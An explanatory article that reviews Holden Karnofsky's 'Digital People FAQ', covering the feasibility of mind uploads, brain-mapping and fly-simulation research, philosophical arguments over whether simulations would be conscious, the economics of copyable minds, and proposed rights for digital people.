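# Karnofsky's "Digital People FAQ" on emulated minds, rights and lock-in

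## What are digital people, and could they be made?

A digital person is a being that exists as computer software and has the moral standing of a human and at least human ability. Holden Karnofsky defined the term this way in July 2021, in two essays on the blog Cold Takes. The main example in both is a detailed simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment, meaning a simulated body and surroundings that supply whatever the person sees, hears and feels. *Digital People FAQ* covers what such beings would be like, whether anyone could make them, and whether they would be conscious and should have human rights. The companion essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, covers their effects on the world, from explosive economic growth to societies that could stay the same for a very long time.

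Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness, now called Coefficient Giving. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. He works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*.

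Both essays belong to Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series, in which he argues that this century may matter more than any other in human history. AI could speed up science so much that radical new technologies arrive quickly, and some of them could lead to a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. Digital people are his example of such a technology. He thinks anything that allowed both the copying of minds and extreme control over their experiences would have similar consequences.

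The FAQ and its companion essay include the same summary table, which makes them easy to confuse. In the FAQ, Karnofsky defends the rows on whether digital people are possible, could do most jobs and would be conscious. He mostly assumes those answers in the companion and argues for the remaining rows.

### Digital people and mind uploads

The FAQ introduces digital people with the example of the American footballer Jerry Rice as he appeared in the video game *Madden NFL 98*. The designers made the character run, catch, drop the ball and react to tackles as much like Rice as they could, and later games did this better. Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine designers improving the character and its world until the simulated Rice gives interviews to virtual reporters, jokes with his virtual children, files his virtual taxes and does everything else exactly as the real Rice would. He writes that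 this character would have a mind that works just like Rice's, and would be a digital person.

The example moves directly from behaviour to mind, but specialists in brain emulation distinguish the two. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Karnofsky's finished Rice does *everything* as Rice would, so he would have to pass that sort of test too, and it is hard to see how game designers could achieve that from match footage.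 Karnofsky's argument that digital people are possible is therefore based on the brain.

A digital person could still deal with the physical world. They could control a robot body, receiving signals from its cameras and microphones and sending back movement commands. Karnofsky thinks digital people could learn to do this because humans can generally learn to control implants. They could also work without a robot body, in a sparse virtual office with a virtual keyboard and a browser connected to the real internet. From there they could answer email, write memos, and make video calls with a virtual face and voice, so working with them would be like working with a colleague one never meets in person.

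A mind upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a digital person made by scanning a human brain and simulating it. Karnofsky concentrates on uploads because they are the easiest kind to picture, but his category is wider. He says most of what he writes would apply to any digital entity that has moral value and human rights and is at least as skilled and ingenious as people today. With enough understanding of these two properties, engineers might design such beings without imitating a brain. Karnofsky thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will differ a good deal from present-day humans by the time they are possible or soon after. In a footnote, he says the two properties might occur in entirely separate entities, with some AI systems having the skills but no moral value, and other digital beings having conscious experience but few skills. In that case, he suggests treating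 a team of the two as a "digital person".

### Four steps to an upload

Karnofsky is plain that nobody could make a digital person in 2021. He would "personally" bet that it will eventually be possible, provided that technology keeps advancing and humanity survives, and he breaks the task of making an upload into four steps:

1. Neuroscientists observe the brain thoroughly enough to characterise the key details of what it is doing.
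2. Programmers write software that simulates those details.
3. A computer runs the software.
4. Someone supplies a good enough virtual body and environment.

Karnofsky guesses that the first step is the hard one, "potentially a very long road, but not an endless one". He also guesses that the computers of 2021 might already be good enough for the third. The last could be quite simple, since a digital person could do a lot just by talking, reading and typing.

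Karnofsky supports that guess with a footnote about computing power, measured in FLOP/s, or basic arithmetic operations per second. His source is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report that Open Philanthropy published. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, including estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part of the brain whose function software can already approximate, and calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy use. He judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software.

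About $10,000 bought a machine capable of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at the time, so reaching the best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take ten machines and cost about $100,000. Karnofsky's high-end figure of 10²² FLOP/s would take 100 million machines and cost about $1 trillion. He calls that probably too much to be worth it, though computing keeps getting cheaper. Carlsmith put the chance that a brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10 per cent. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would cost about $100 billion.

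Estimates of the cost of simulating the brain's biology are higher. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 figures for the three levels of detail that their workshop participants found most plausible. The table gives their cost at Karnofsky's 2021 rate.

| FLOP/s | What the figure is for | Cost at $10,000 per 10¹⁴ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's best guess for matching the brain's task performance | $100,000 |
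| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, lowest of the three levels | $100 million |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, middle level; also Karnofsky's high-end figure | $1 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom, highest of the three levels | $1,000 trillion |

A program that tracked every ion channel, protein and chemical signal in the brain's neurons would need an enormous number of operations for every moment of thought. If most of that activity doesn't affect the signals that leave the brain, a program could use fewer operations by omitting it or replacing it with a simpler calculation that gives the same result. Karnofsky concedes that matching inputs and outputs might not be enough for consciousness, though he guesses that it would be.

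The lower estimates in the table suit a mind upload less well than they suit AI. Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to do the things human brains can do, not to reproduce one individual's habits and memories. A programmer also has to know which biology makes no difference before leaving it out, so the reduction in computing at step three depends on success at step one. Carlsmith also set aside computer memory and the speed of moving data, which Zanichelli and colleagues now regard as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

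Still, later work supports Karnofsky's view that hardware is not the hard part. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The machine sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 24 times Carlsmith's best guess. But the network does not reproduce any particular person's brain, because Feng and colleagues lacked the data to do so. They took the density of connections between regions from MRI scans and chose the individual synapses at random. These synapses never change, so the model cannot learn.

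### Mapped and simulated brains

Observing a brain involves mapping which neurons connect to which and recording what the neurons do. Mapping has gone further. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections in it and call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. Even with AI tracing the cells, the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

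In mammals, only fragments of the brain have been mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and a similar volume of human cortex, which is 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in the human sample.

Recording lags behind, and as of 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, usually too slowly to detect individual electrical pulses.

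A map of an animal's wiring can be far from a working copy of the animal. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, yet OpenWorm, a community project begun in 2011 to simulate the whole worm, had reached only basic locomotion when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it. Finding food by smell, seeking a preferred temperature and learning were still goals. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some simple sensory integration.

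Fly simulations attracted far more attention in 2026. In March the company Eon Systems described a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a model of about 140,000 neurons, with wiring from a real fly, sends a handful of signals to the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, turn those signals into leg movements. The simulation largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

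Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a harder test, with no training. They turned the connectome of a female fly into a network of 172,433 simple spiking units, kept the settings from an earlier brain model, and put the network in a simulated body in arenas with walls and 32 sources of odour. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the sources. It reached only 18 per cent when they shuffled the wiring so that each neuron kept the same number and type of connections but had different partners. The difference is good evidence that the specific wiring helps the simulated fly find odours.

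However, the network controls less of the simulated fly's behaviour than the headline figure suggests. It supplies the attraction or aversion to an odour, and a hand-written rule uses this to calculate the fly's turn. A smell also activated 68 per cent of the cells in a memory centre, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. The simulated fly could learn to avoid one odour specifically only after the team weakened one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength. In a separate test of 15 pathways with known functions, seven behaved as they do in the animal. One of the failures involved an electrical connection between cells, a type of connection the wiring diagram does not record.

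Lifelike movement proves little about whether a brain has been emulated. In August, Tuthill and three co-authors showed this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by connecting the wiring of a worm to the body of a fly and training an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the realism came from the training. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found the same weakness in many of the fly-brain videos that spread online that September, and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a wiring diagram gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells.

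### Why Karnofsky expected AI to get there first

Karnofsky wrote in the FAQ that neuroscience did not seem anywhere near mind uploading and that he knew of no good way to forecast when it would be. He still thought digital people could arrive within a few decades, because he expected advanced AI to come first and dramatically speed up research of every kind, including neuroscience. Elsewhere in the series, he uses the term PASTA for AI that automates scientific and technological advancement. His timescale therefore rests on a forecast about AI. Whether such AI would leave any work for digital people is a separate question.

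Brain mapping offers a small preview of how digital people might be made. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, with AI doing much of the tracing. At $100 each, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. But Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to mapping a mammal's brain, and a preserved brain does not decay while researchers wait for better tools.

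But they expect physical limits to make recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, however much labour goes into it. They propose instead to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its activity, then apply that rule to a map of a larger brain. AI might well be good at finding such a rule, but the rule would have to carry over from flies to the human cortex. Flies' brains are much alike, and their wiring largely fixes what they do. In mammals, Mineault points out, learning shapes much of the brain's function. What a person has learned is also the part that an upload would most need to get right.

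## Would a digital copy of a person be conscious?

Suppose a digital person puts a virtual hand on a virtual stove. The software simulating their brain receives the signals a burnt hand would send, processes them as a human brain would, and sends back commands to cry "Ow!" and pull the hand away. Karnofsky asks whether the digital person feels pain, and whether we should wish someone had prevented it.

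Karnofsky thinks that a simulation of a human would be conscious if it were accurate and detailed enough. He expects it to be just as conscious as a human, and whatever makes humans conscious would make the simulation conscious too. He treats this as a question of philosophy, not physics or biology, and says a full answer is outside the scope of the FAQ. He finds it hard to assign a probability to the claim because its meaning isn't totally clear, but believes it is the best conclusion available given the state of academic philosophy of mind. He supports it with two thought experiments and an estimate of what philosophers believe.

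### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In the first thought experiment, someone replaces one of Karnofsky's neurons with a "digital neuron", an electronic device that records the signals from neighbouring cells and responds in exactly the same pattern as the old neuron. His behaviour stays the same. They then replace his other neurons one by one until his brain is entirely electronic. Finally, they take the devices out of his head and feed them similar signals directly, which leaves a simulation of his brain running on a computer. Karnofsky says he would have noticed nothing at any stage.

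The philosopher Robert Long, in *Digital people*, reconstructs this as an argument that assumes the opposite of its conclusion and derives something absurd. He calls the final simulation Digital-Holden:

1. Assume that Digital-Holden is not conscious.
2. Then consciousness vanished during the replacement, either suddenly or by fading gradually.
3. Karnofsky could not notice or report this, because noticing and reporting are behaviours and the replacement leaves behaviour unchanged.
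4. So his experience changed radically while he went on behaving like a normal human.
5. We have no reason to think that experience and behaviour come apart like this, so we should reject the assumption in step 1.

The argument is a version of the philosopher David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers describes a brain by its functional organisation, meaning its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. He argues that any two systems whose organisation is the same in fine enough detail have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

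Chalmers considers the two possibilities in step 2 separately. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience, and swapping the neuron back and forth would make the experience blink on and off. He finds that very implausible, since no known law of nature has such jumps. If consciousness faded, someone halfway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, would be wrong about his own experience. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown.

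Karnofsky's version of the argument is weakest at this halfway stage. He reasons that if he noticed his thoughts becoming less vivid, he might remark on it, which can't happen because his behaviour can't change. This rules out only a change he reports. He might notice a change and be unable to report it, or his experience might fade without his noticing.

The philosopher John Searle imagined the first of these, in which a patient having a vision test wants to cry out that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that a new belief such as "I can't see anything" must correspond to some new process in the brain. The patient's remaining neurons are doing what they always did, so there is no new process for that belief to correspond to.

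To rule out a change that nobody notices, Chalmers adds a premise that Karnofsky leaves unstated: a rational, conscious being whose mind is working normally can generally judge its own experience correctly. Joe would violate this premise, because he would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing. Chalmers considers that much less plausible than Joe's experience staying the same, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible. He also concedes that a completely unconscious system might wrongly claim to be conscious, because in a sense there would be nobody there to be wrong, so the argument depends on whether a conscious being like Joe could be so mistaken.

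Some people with brain damage are blind but believe they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to observe his own experience is plainly failing, and that Chalmers can call that ability healthy only by assuming that normal functioning is all that matters. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports this objection and finds it understandable, but wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair Chalmers's argument.

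Mogensen offers another reply, using the example of a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether a bronze of Aristotle is still there, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it could become unclear whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, while remaining clear that he has no other. Joe would then never have a faded experience to be mistaken about. A defender of biology can use this reply to resist the argument, but must accept two disputed claims. The first is that consciousness has borderline cases, which many philosophers deny. The second is that the brain activity behind an experience forms a single whole, so that replacing all the visual neurons first would not simply leave Joe blind and otherwise conscious.

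Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that Digital-Holden has *some* experience, whereas Karnofsky claims that digital people would be conscious to the same degree as humans. Chalmers also argues that the experience would be the same, using a thought experiment in which someone flips a switch between a neural circuit in a person's brain and an electronic duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, the person could see an apple change from red to blue and back without noticing, even while paying full attention.

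### Could an electronic part do a neuron's job?

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith denies that anyone could carry out the replacement as described. In a related talk that Long quotes, he says that philosophers devised these arguments when they thought of neurons as switches. Real neurons also take part in the diffusion of small molecules, respond to blood flow, and change with the activity of their genes. Their own activity changes them too, so they don't respond to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice.

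An electronic part could not do all of this exactly as a living cell does. As more cells were replaced, the brain would work more and more differently, and the person's behaviour would change too. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, expects the first differences to be tiny, such as a millisecond's delay or a millimetre's difference in a hand movement. Step 3 of the argument would then be false, and the person's experience could change too.

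Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems with the same functional organisation, so it still stands if silicon can't reproduce a brain's organisation. That doesn't help Karnofsky, who needs a digital person that someone could build. Chalmers also replies that brains are noisy, so a copy is as good as the original if its responses stay within the range of the brain's own random variation. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, answers that small differences compound over time, so comparing single responses misses their importance.

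A millisecond's delay is a poor reason to think that someone has stopped being conscious, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't claim otherwise. He says his objection removes a reason for thinking that the material doesn't matter to consciousness, but leaves open whether it does. He guesses that consciousness depends on signals between individual cells combined with electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain.

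Godfrey-Smith cites an experiment in which Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. When the team stimulated a reward circuit to make the smaller one more attractive, a rhythm in the fly's brain synchronized with the smaller object's flicker. This is evidence that such rhythms have a role in attention, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires them. Block asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on our experience if the rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith called it a good question.

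### Simulating the biology as well

Long accepts that Godfrey-Smith's objection damages the replacement argument, but points out that Karnofsky is mainly interested in simulations. An electronic neuron has to work among the real molecules and blood of a living brain, whereas a simulation's programmers can simulate the neurotransmitters, blood flow and supporting cells too, in as much detail as necessary, if they have the computing power. Godfrey-Smith himself allows that someone might model these activities in a system built from scratch.

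But the replacement argument doesn't cover a simulation of this kind. It depends on going from the biological brain to the digital one in small steps, so that we can ask what Joe experiences partway through. Long finds it hard to see what those steps would be for a simulation that includes the whole biology of the brain.

Chalmers imagines a gradual route from a brain to something resembling a computer running a simulation. Tiny people first take over the work of individual neurons. Each then takes on the work of more neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person is doing everything. But Godfrey-Smith rejects the first step, which replaces neurons with exact substitutes.

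Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes between representing a process and carrying it out. A computer can store and rapidly update numbers that represent the strength of an electrical rhythm at each point in the brain. He says this doesn't produce the rhythm, and that a conscious machine would need some physical version of it. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the usual counterexample that a simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet.

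The disagreement is about whether consciousness depends on processing information or on a particular physical process. In the first case, a good enough simulation of a person would be conscious. In the second, adding detail to the software wouldn't make it conscious. Godfrey-Smith leans heavily towards the second view, and in *Simulation Scenarios* (2024) gives a 10 per cent probability that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible at all.

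### A copy that insists it is conscious

In his second thought experiment, Karnofsky imagines talking to a digital copy of himself that reacts to everything just as he would. The copy says it is conscious when he asks, and still says so after he shows it that it is a simulation, as he would if someone showed him the same about himself. The copy reasons as he does and has access to the same facts, so he asks what rational basis he could have for thinking it wrong.

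Long calls this the "parity of reasoning" argument and thinks that it succeeds, unlike the first argument. A successful simulation is, almost by definition, functionally equivalent to the original, so the copy's reasoning works like Karnofsky's. Long thinks it probably follows that the two are also equivalent in consciousness.

Someone who doubts that simulations are conscious can reply that the copy would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. Its programmers built it to respond as Karnofsky does, and Karnofsky says he is conscious, so the copy's answer is no evidence that it is. Karnofsky's own claim is different, the sceptic adds, because he bases it on his experience rather than on hearing himself say it.

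Karnofsky assumes that consciousness, whatever else it is, causes people to say they are conscious. If his brain were a computer sending the same output signals, he would say all the same things, so he reasons that the neurons themselves play no role in producing those statements. He concludes that their cause must be the pattern of information processing, which a digital copy shares.

If the same processing can produce the words "I am conscious" in a digital copy that has no experience, then Karnofsky would have said those words whether or not he had any experience. Someone who doubts that the copy is conscious therefore has to explain why his own belief that he is conscious isn't true only by luck. He could answer that in his case the neurons' physical activity is the experience, and so causes what he says, while something else causes the copy's words. That answer is consistent, but it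 assumes that the material matters, just as Karnofsky's argument assumes that only the pattern does.

The argument therefore shows that denying consciousness to a copy has an awkward consequence, which is less than Long credits it with. The argument also depends on the copy reasoning like the original. It wouldn't apply to an imitation that had merely learned to say what Karnofsky says, even though the imitation would give the same answers.

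Karnofsky adds that many physicists think the universe can only be fundamentally understood as patterns of information processing, so the difference between neurons and computer chips is unlikely to be "deep". But if everything is information processing, hurricanes and kidneys are too, and we would still need to know which patterns are conscious.

### What philosophers think

Karnofsky expects his view to be fairly common among philosophers of mind. In a footnote, he cites the PhilPapers Surveys, in which 56.5 per cent of philosophers endorsed physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 27.1 per cent rejected it. He expects the "vast majority" of physicalists to agree that a detailed enough simulation of a human would be conscious, though he says this is only his impression of the field.

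Those figures come from a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers. The 1,785 respondents to a larger survey in 2020 answered several questions closer to Karnofsky's claim. Bourget (2021) announced the results in *Results of 2020 PhilPapers Survey* on 1 November 2021, a few months after the FAQ came out. The table gives the percentages of the 2020 respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question in the 2020 survey | More favourable to digital people | Less favourable | Other or undecided |
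|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 51.9 | No: 32.1 | 15.9 |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes: 39.2 | No: 26.8 | 34.0 |
| If a digital emulation replaces your brain, do you survive? | Survival: 27.5 | Death: 54.2 | 18.4 |
| If a teletransporter rebuilds you from new matter, do you survive? | Survival: 35.2 | Death: 40.1 | 24.8 |

Support for conscious AI is well below support for physicalism. At most about three-quarters of the physicalists said yes to conscious AI, and the share is probably lower because some non-physicalists, such as Chalmers, also think machines could be conscious. But more philosophers said yes than no. Some of the rest may have doubted that anyone would ever build the right kind of AI, and that doubt is compatible with Karnofsky's claim.

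The uploading result is only weak evidence against Karnofsky, because the question was about survival and a philosopher can believe that an emulation would be conscious but would be somebody else. On the teletransporter question, 40.1 per cent of respondents chose death even though the rebuilt person is made of ordinary flesh, so their doubts were probably about identity rather than consciousness.

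In the survey, 33 per cent of respondents favoured functionalism as a theory of consciousness. Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does, not by the material that does it. It is the theory that most directly supports Karnofsky's position, and it was the most popular option, though well short of a majority. The survey had no question about whether a detailed simulation of a human would be conscious, so it can't confirm or refute his estimate, but its results support "fairly common" better than "vast majority".

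### Is biological naturalism still fringe?

Karnofsky's inference from physicalism to conscious simulations also depends on setting aside biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on biological properties that a computer program lacks. He calls this view "fringe/unpopular". Long says that Godfrey-Smith is instead a functionalist who thinks fine biological details matter because of what they do. Godfrey-Smith now welcomes the biological label, and *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (Schwitzgebel 2026) lists him among the biological naturalists with Block, Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

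Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone isn't enough. He has done the most to bring this view into the current debate about AI. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but would become more plausible if AI became more like a brain or a living thing. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with about 50 commentaries.

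One of Seth's arguments, reproduced in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, is that brain activity is tied to continuous time because living things must continuously resist decay. Algorithms, he says, are not tied to time in this way. An algorithm is a sequence of steps, and it gives the same result however long each step takes. A mind upload would likewise give the same result if its owner slowed it down or paused it. A defender of uploads can answer that the simulation represents the timing of the original brain, but this returns to the dispute over whether representing a process amounts to carrying it out.

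Seth also relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Godfrey-Smith, an ally of Seth's, rejects this part of his view in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025). He argues that animals act to get things done, and that reducing surprise is only sometimes a way to do that. A male funnel-web spider, for example, can avoid surprises for years by staying in its den, but it has to leave to mate.

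Other commentators question whether life is the right dividing line. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* goes further and says it is very unlikely that anyone can convincingly limit which materials could support consciousness. Schwitzgebel objects that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters, and finds neither of the two main versions entirely compelling.

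It is no longer fair to call this position fringe, because prominent researchers defend it and a leading journal has published such a long debate about it. It is harder to tell whether the position is still unpopular, because it wasn't an answer option in the 2020 survey and many of the commentaries are critical.

Not all of its defenders rule out artificial minds. Godfrey-Smith thinks engineers might be able to build a conscious machine with the right physical activity, but only by using new hardware. That requirement would matter for digital people because Karnofsky's predictions depend on copying them as easily as other software. Godfrey-Smith notes that simulated minds are cheap only if ordinary computers can run conscious software.

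### If digital people were not conscious

Karnofsky argues that most of his predictions would hold even if he were wrong and digital people were not conscious. Unconscious duplicates of humans could still be enormously productive, and researchers could study them to learn about human behaviour. They would believe they were conscious, since they would be simulations of people who do. They could spread through space and set up stable societies to preserve the values they cared about. Because of their numbers and productivity, he would expect them to determine the long-run future of the galaxy, including what life was like for biological humans.

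The prediction about productivity is the safest, since it requires only that the copies do useful work. The prediction about social science depends on why the copies lack consciousness. Karnofsky imagines duplicates that behave exactly like people but have no experience. If Godfrey-Smith is right, a copy that left out important biology would also behave differently, and researchers would have to check how closely its reactions matched a real person's.

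If digital copies were not conscious, their lives would lose moral importance. None of them would suffer in a cruel virtual environment or benefit from a pleasant one, and the case for giving them human rights would lose its main support. They would probably not count as digital people under Karnofsky's definition, which requires the moral standing of a human. They would still insist that they were conscious and might well demand rights, so biological humans would have to decide whether to believe them.

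Karnofsky concludes that the overall stakes would be lower but still high. He doesn't discuss the possibility that unconscious copies could replace most biological humans, perhaps because people uploaded themselves believing they would survive. This could raise the stakes, because hardly anyone would be left to enjoy the future the copies built.

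## What would copying people do to the economy, and what rights would the copies need?

Digital people could work whether or not they were conscious, and a company that needed more of them could copy them like any other file. *The Duplicator* (Karnofsky, 2021) illustrates what this might do to an economy with a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes copies of Calvin. In Karnofsky's version, the copies are adults with all the original's memories and skills, and people can make as many as they can pay for. He later told a reader that the machine stands in for digital people or advanced AI.

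Some of the economic gain would come from copying people who are hard to replace. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for, and other copies could take up physics. But Karnofsky expects population growth to have the larger effect.

### Why more people could mean faster growth

In standard economic models, output depends on labour, on capital such as machines and energy, and on productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital produces. People supply labour and have ideas that raise productivity. If the extra output lets them have more children, more people will then have ideas. Models that include this loop predict that growth will keep getting faster. Karnofsky thinks these models fit the past 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes that this is disputed.

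Over the last few hundred years, however, growth has been roughly steady. Karnofsky links this to the demographic transition, in which people had fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. Raising a child takes many years and a lot of personal care. A copy could start work immediately and would need only resources, so a richer society could once again turn its output into more people.

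Karnofsky gives an example in a footnote in which 100 people produce 100 units of output, each copy costs 10 units, and the ideas of 100 people raise productivity by 5 per cent. The table is a reconstruction from those figures. It assumes that people spend all their output on copies and that ideas increase in proportion to population, so 110 people raise productivity by 5.5 per cent.

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth (%) | Output if population stays at 100 |
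|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | – | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 15.5 | 105 |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.11 | 134.6 | 16.6 | 110.3 |
| 4 | 135.0 | 1.18 | 158.7 | 17.8 | 115.8 |

With a fixed population, growth stays at 5 per cent a year. If people can be copied, output is only modestly higher at first, but under the same rules it reaches about 6,400 in year 15, compared with 198 for the fixed population, and then more than doubles the next year.

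A real economy would grow more slowly than the one in this example, where people spend everything on copies and nothing on food, and each new worker produces as much as the last even without new machines. Ideas may also get harder to find. Karnofsky says a larger population speeds up technology only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. If productivity rose by just 5 per cent a year regardless of population, growth in the example would still increase because each person could afford more copies, but it would reach only 16.6 per cent by year 4.

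Karnofsky notes that continuing the historical pattern would loosely imply an infinitely large economy within about a century, which is impossible because atoms and energy would run out. He thinks the economy could double every year or even every month before then, compared with every few decades over the last hundred years.

### Fast workers and temporary copies

Digital people could have a larger effect than the Duplicator because software can also run at different speeds. In the companion essay, Karnofsky suggests digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than biological humans. A manager could speed up whichever team had fallen behind, so that every part of a complicated project was ready on time.

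Digital people could also make temporary copies, which do one task and then either stop or retire to run slowly and cheaply. Someone stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different approach, and then duplicate only the most successful one.

Copies would be useful in social science too. Today, a trial of meditation needs many volunteers, because people differ in many other ways. A digital person could have a copy meditate for several years at high speed and see how it turned out. Experimenters could pay New Yorkers to make copies who move to Chicago, and a copy who regretted the move could choose to replace itself with a copy of the person who had stayed.

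Digital people would be poor substitutes for humans in jobs that need a human body. Karnofsky thinks this would hardly slow growth, since sustaining it would require only more computers for digital people to run on. They could design the chips and solar panels themselves and direct robots to do the mining and manufacturing.

### Would AI already be doing the work?

Long argues in *Digital people* that the economic case for digital people is weaker if advanced AI arrives first, as Karnofsky expects. An AI that could invent the necessary neuroscience tools could presumably also answer the phone and send emails. It would probably need much less computing power than a digital person, since it would not have to simulate neurotransmitters or supporting cells. Long expects people to create some digital people for immortality or research, but doubts that these digital people could compete with AI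 for most paid work. He calls this part of his essay free-form speculation.

A reader raised a similar objection when Karnofsky posted the Cold Takes FAQ on the Effective Altruism Forum. Karnofsky agreed that advanced AI could probably spread through the galaxy without digital people. But he replied that if AI stayed under human control, digital people might be important for steering what it built. They could reflect on values, negotiate with one another, and design and supervise AI systems.

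Long has the better argument about ordinary work. AI systems in 2026 already write software, answer customers' questions and help with research, while nobody has uploaded even a fly. Companies can copy AI workers too, so the growth loop could still operate, but digital people might then be a small part of the resulting economy.

Steering AI systems is a more plausible job for digital people, though Karnofsky doesn't explain in his reply why biological humans couldn't do it. The most likely reason is that a human supervisor would struggle to follow AI systems that ran thousands of times faster than a biological brain.

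### Living on someone else's server

Whatever work they did, digital people would exist only while somebody ran the computers. In the Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky imagines a society that has prepared for this. He says the story is somewhat optimistic and that none of his other arguments depend on it. Tens of thousands of people upload themselves and live among simple virtual offices, apartments and parks on a privately owned server. "Prescient regulation" gives them several protections:

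- They are people with full legal rights, and neither their creators nor the server company own them.
- Each has a prepaid contract that can keep them running until at least 100 years after their biological original was born.
- They receive full information about their situation, including how to contact key people. At first, only adults can upload themselves.
- Their first environment has plenty of virtual food and no violence, and they start with some money in the bank.
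- The server owner can't change the environment significantly without the consent of the people living in it.
- The owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.
- Copies have their own rights and owe their creators nothing. Anyone who makes a copy must provide it with the same guarantee of a long life.

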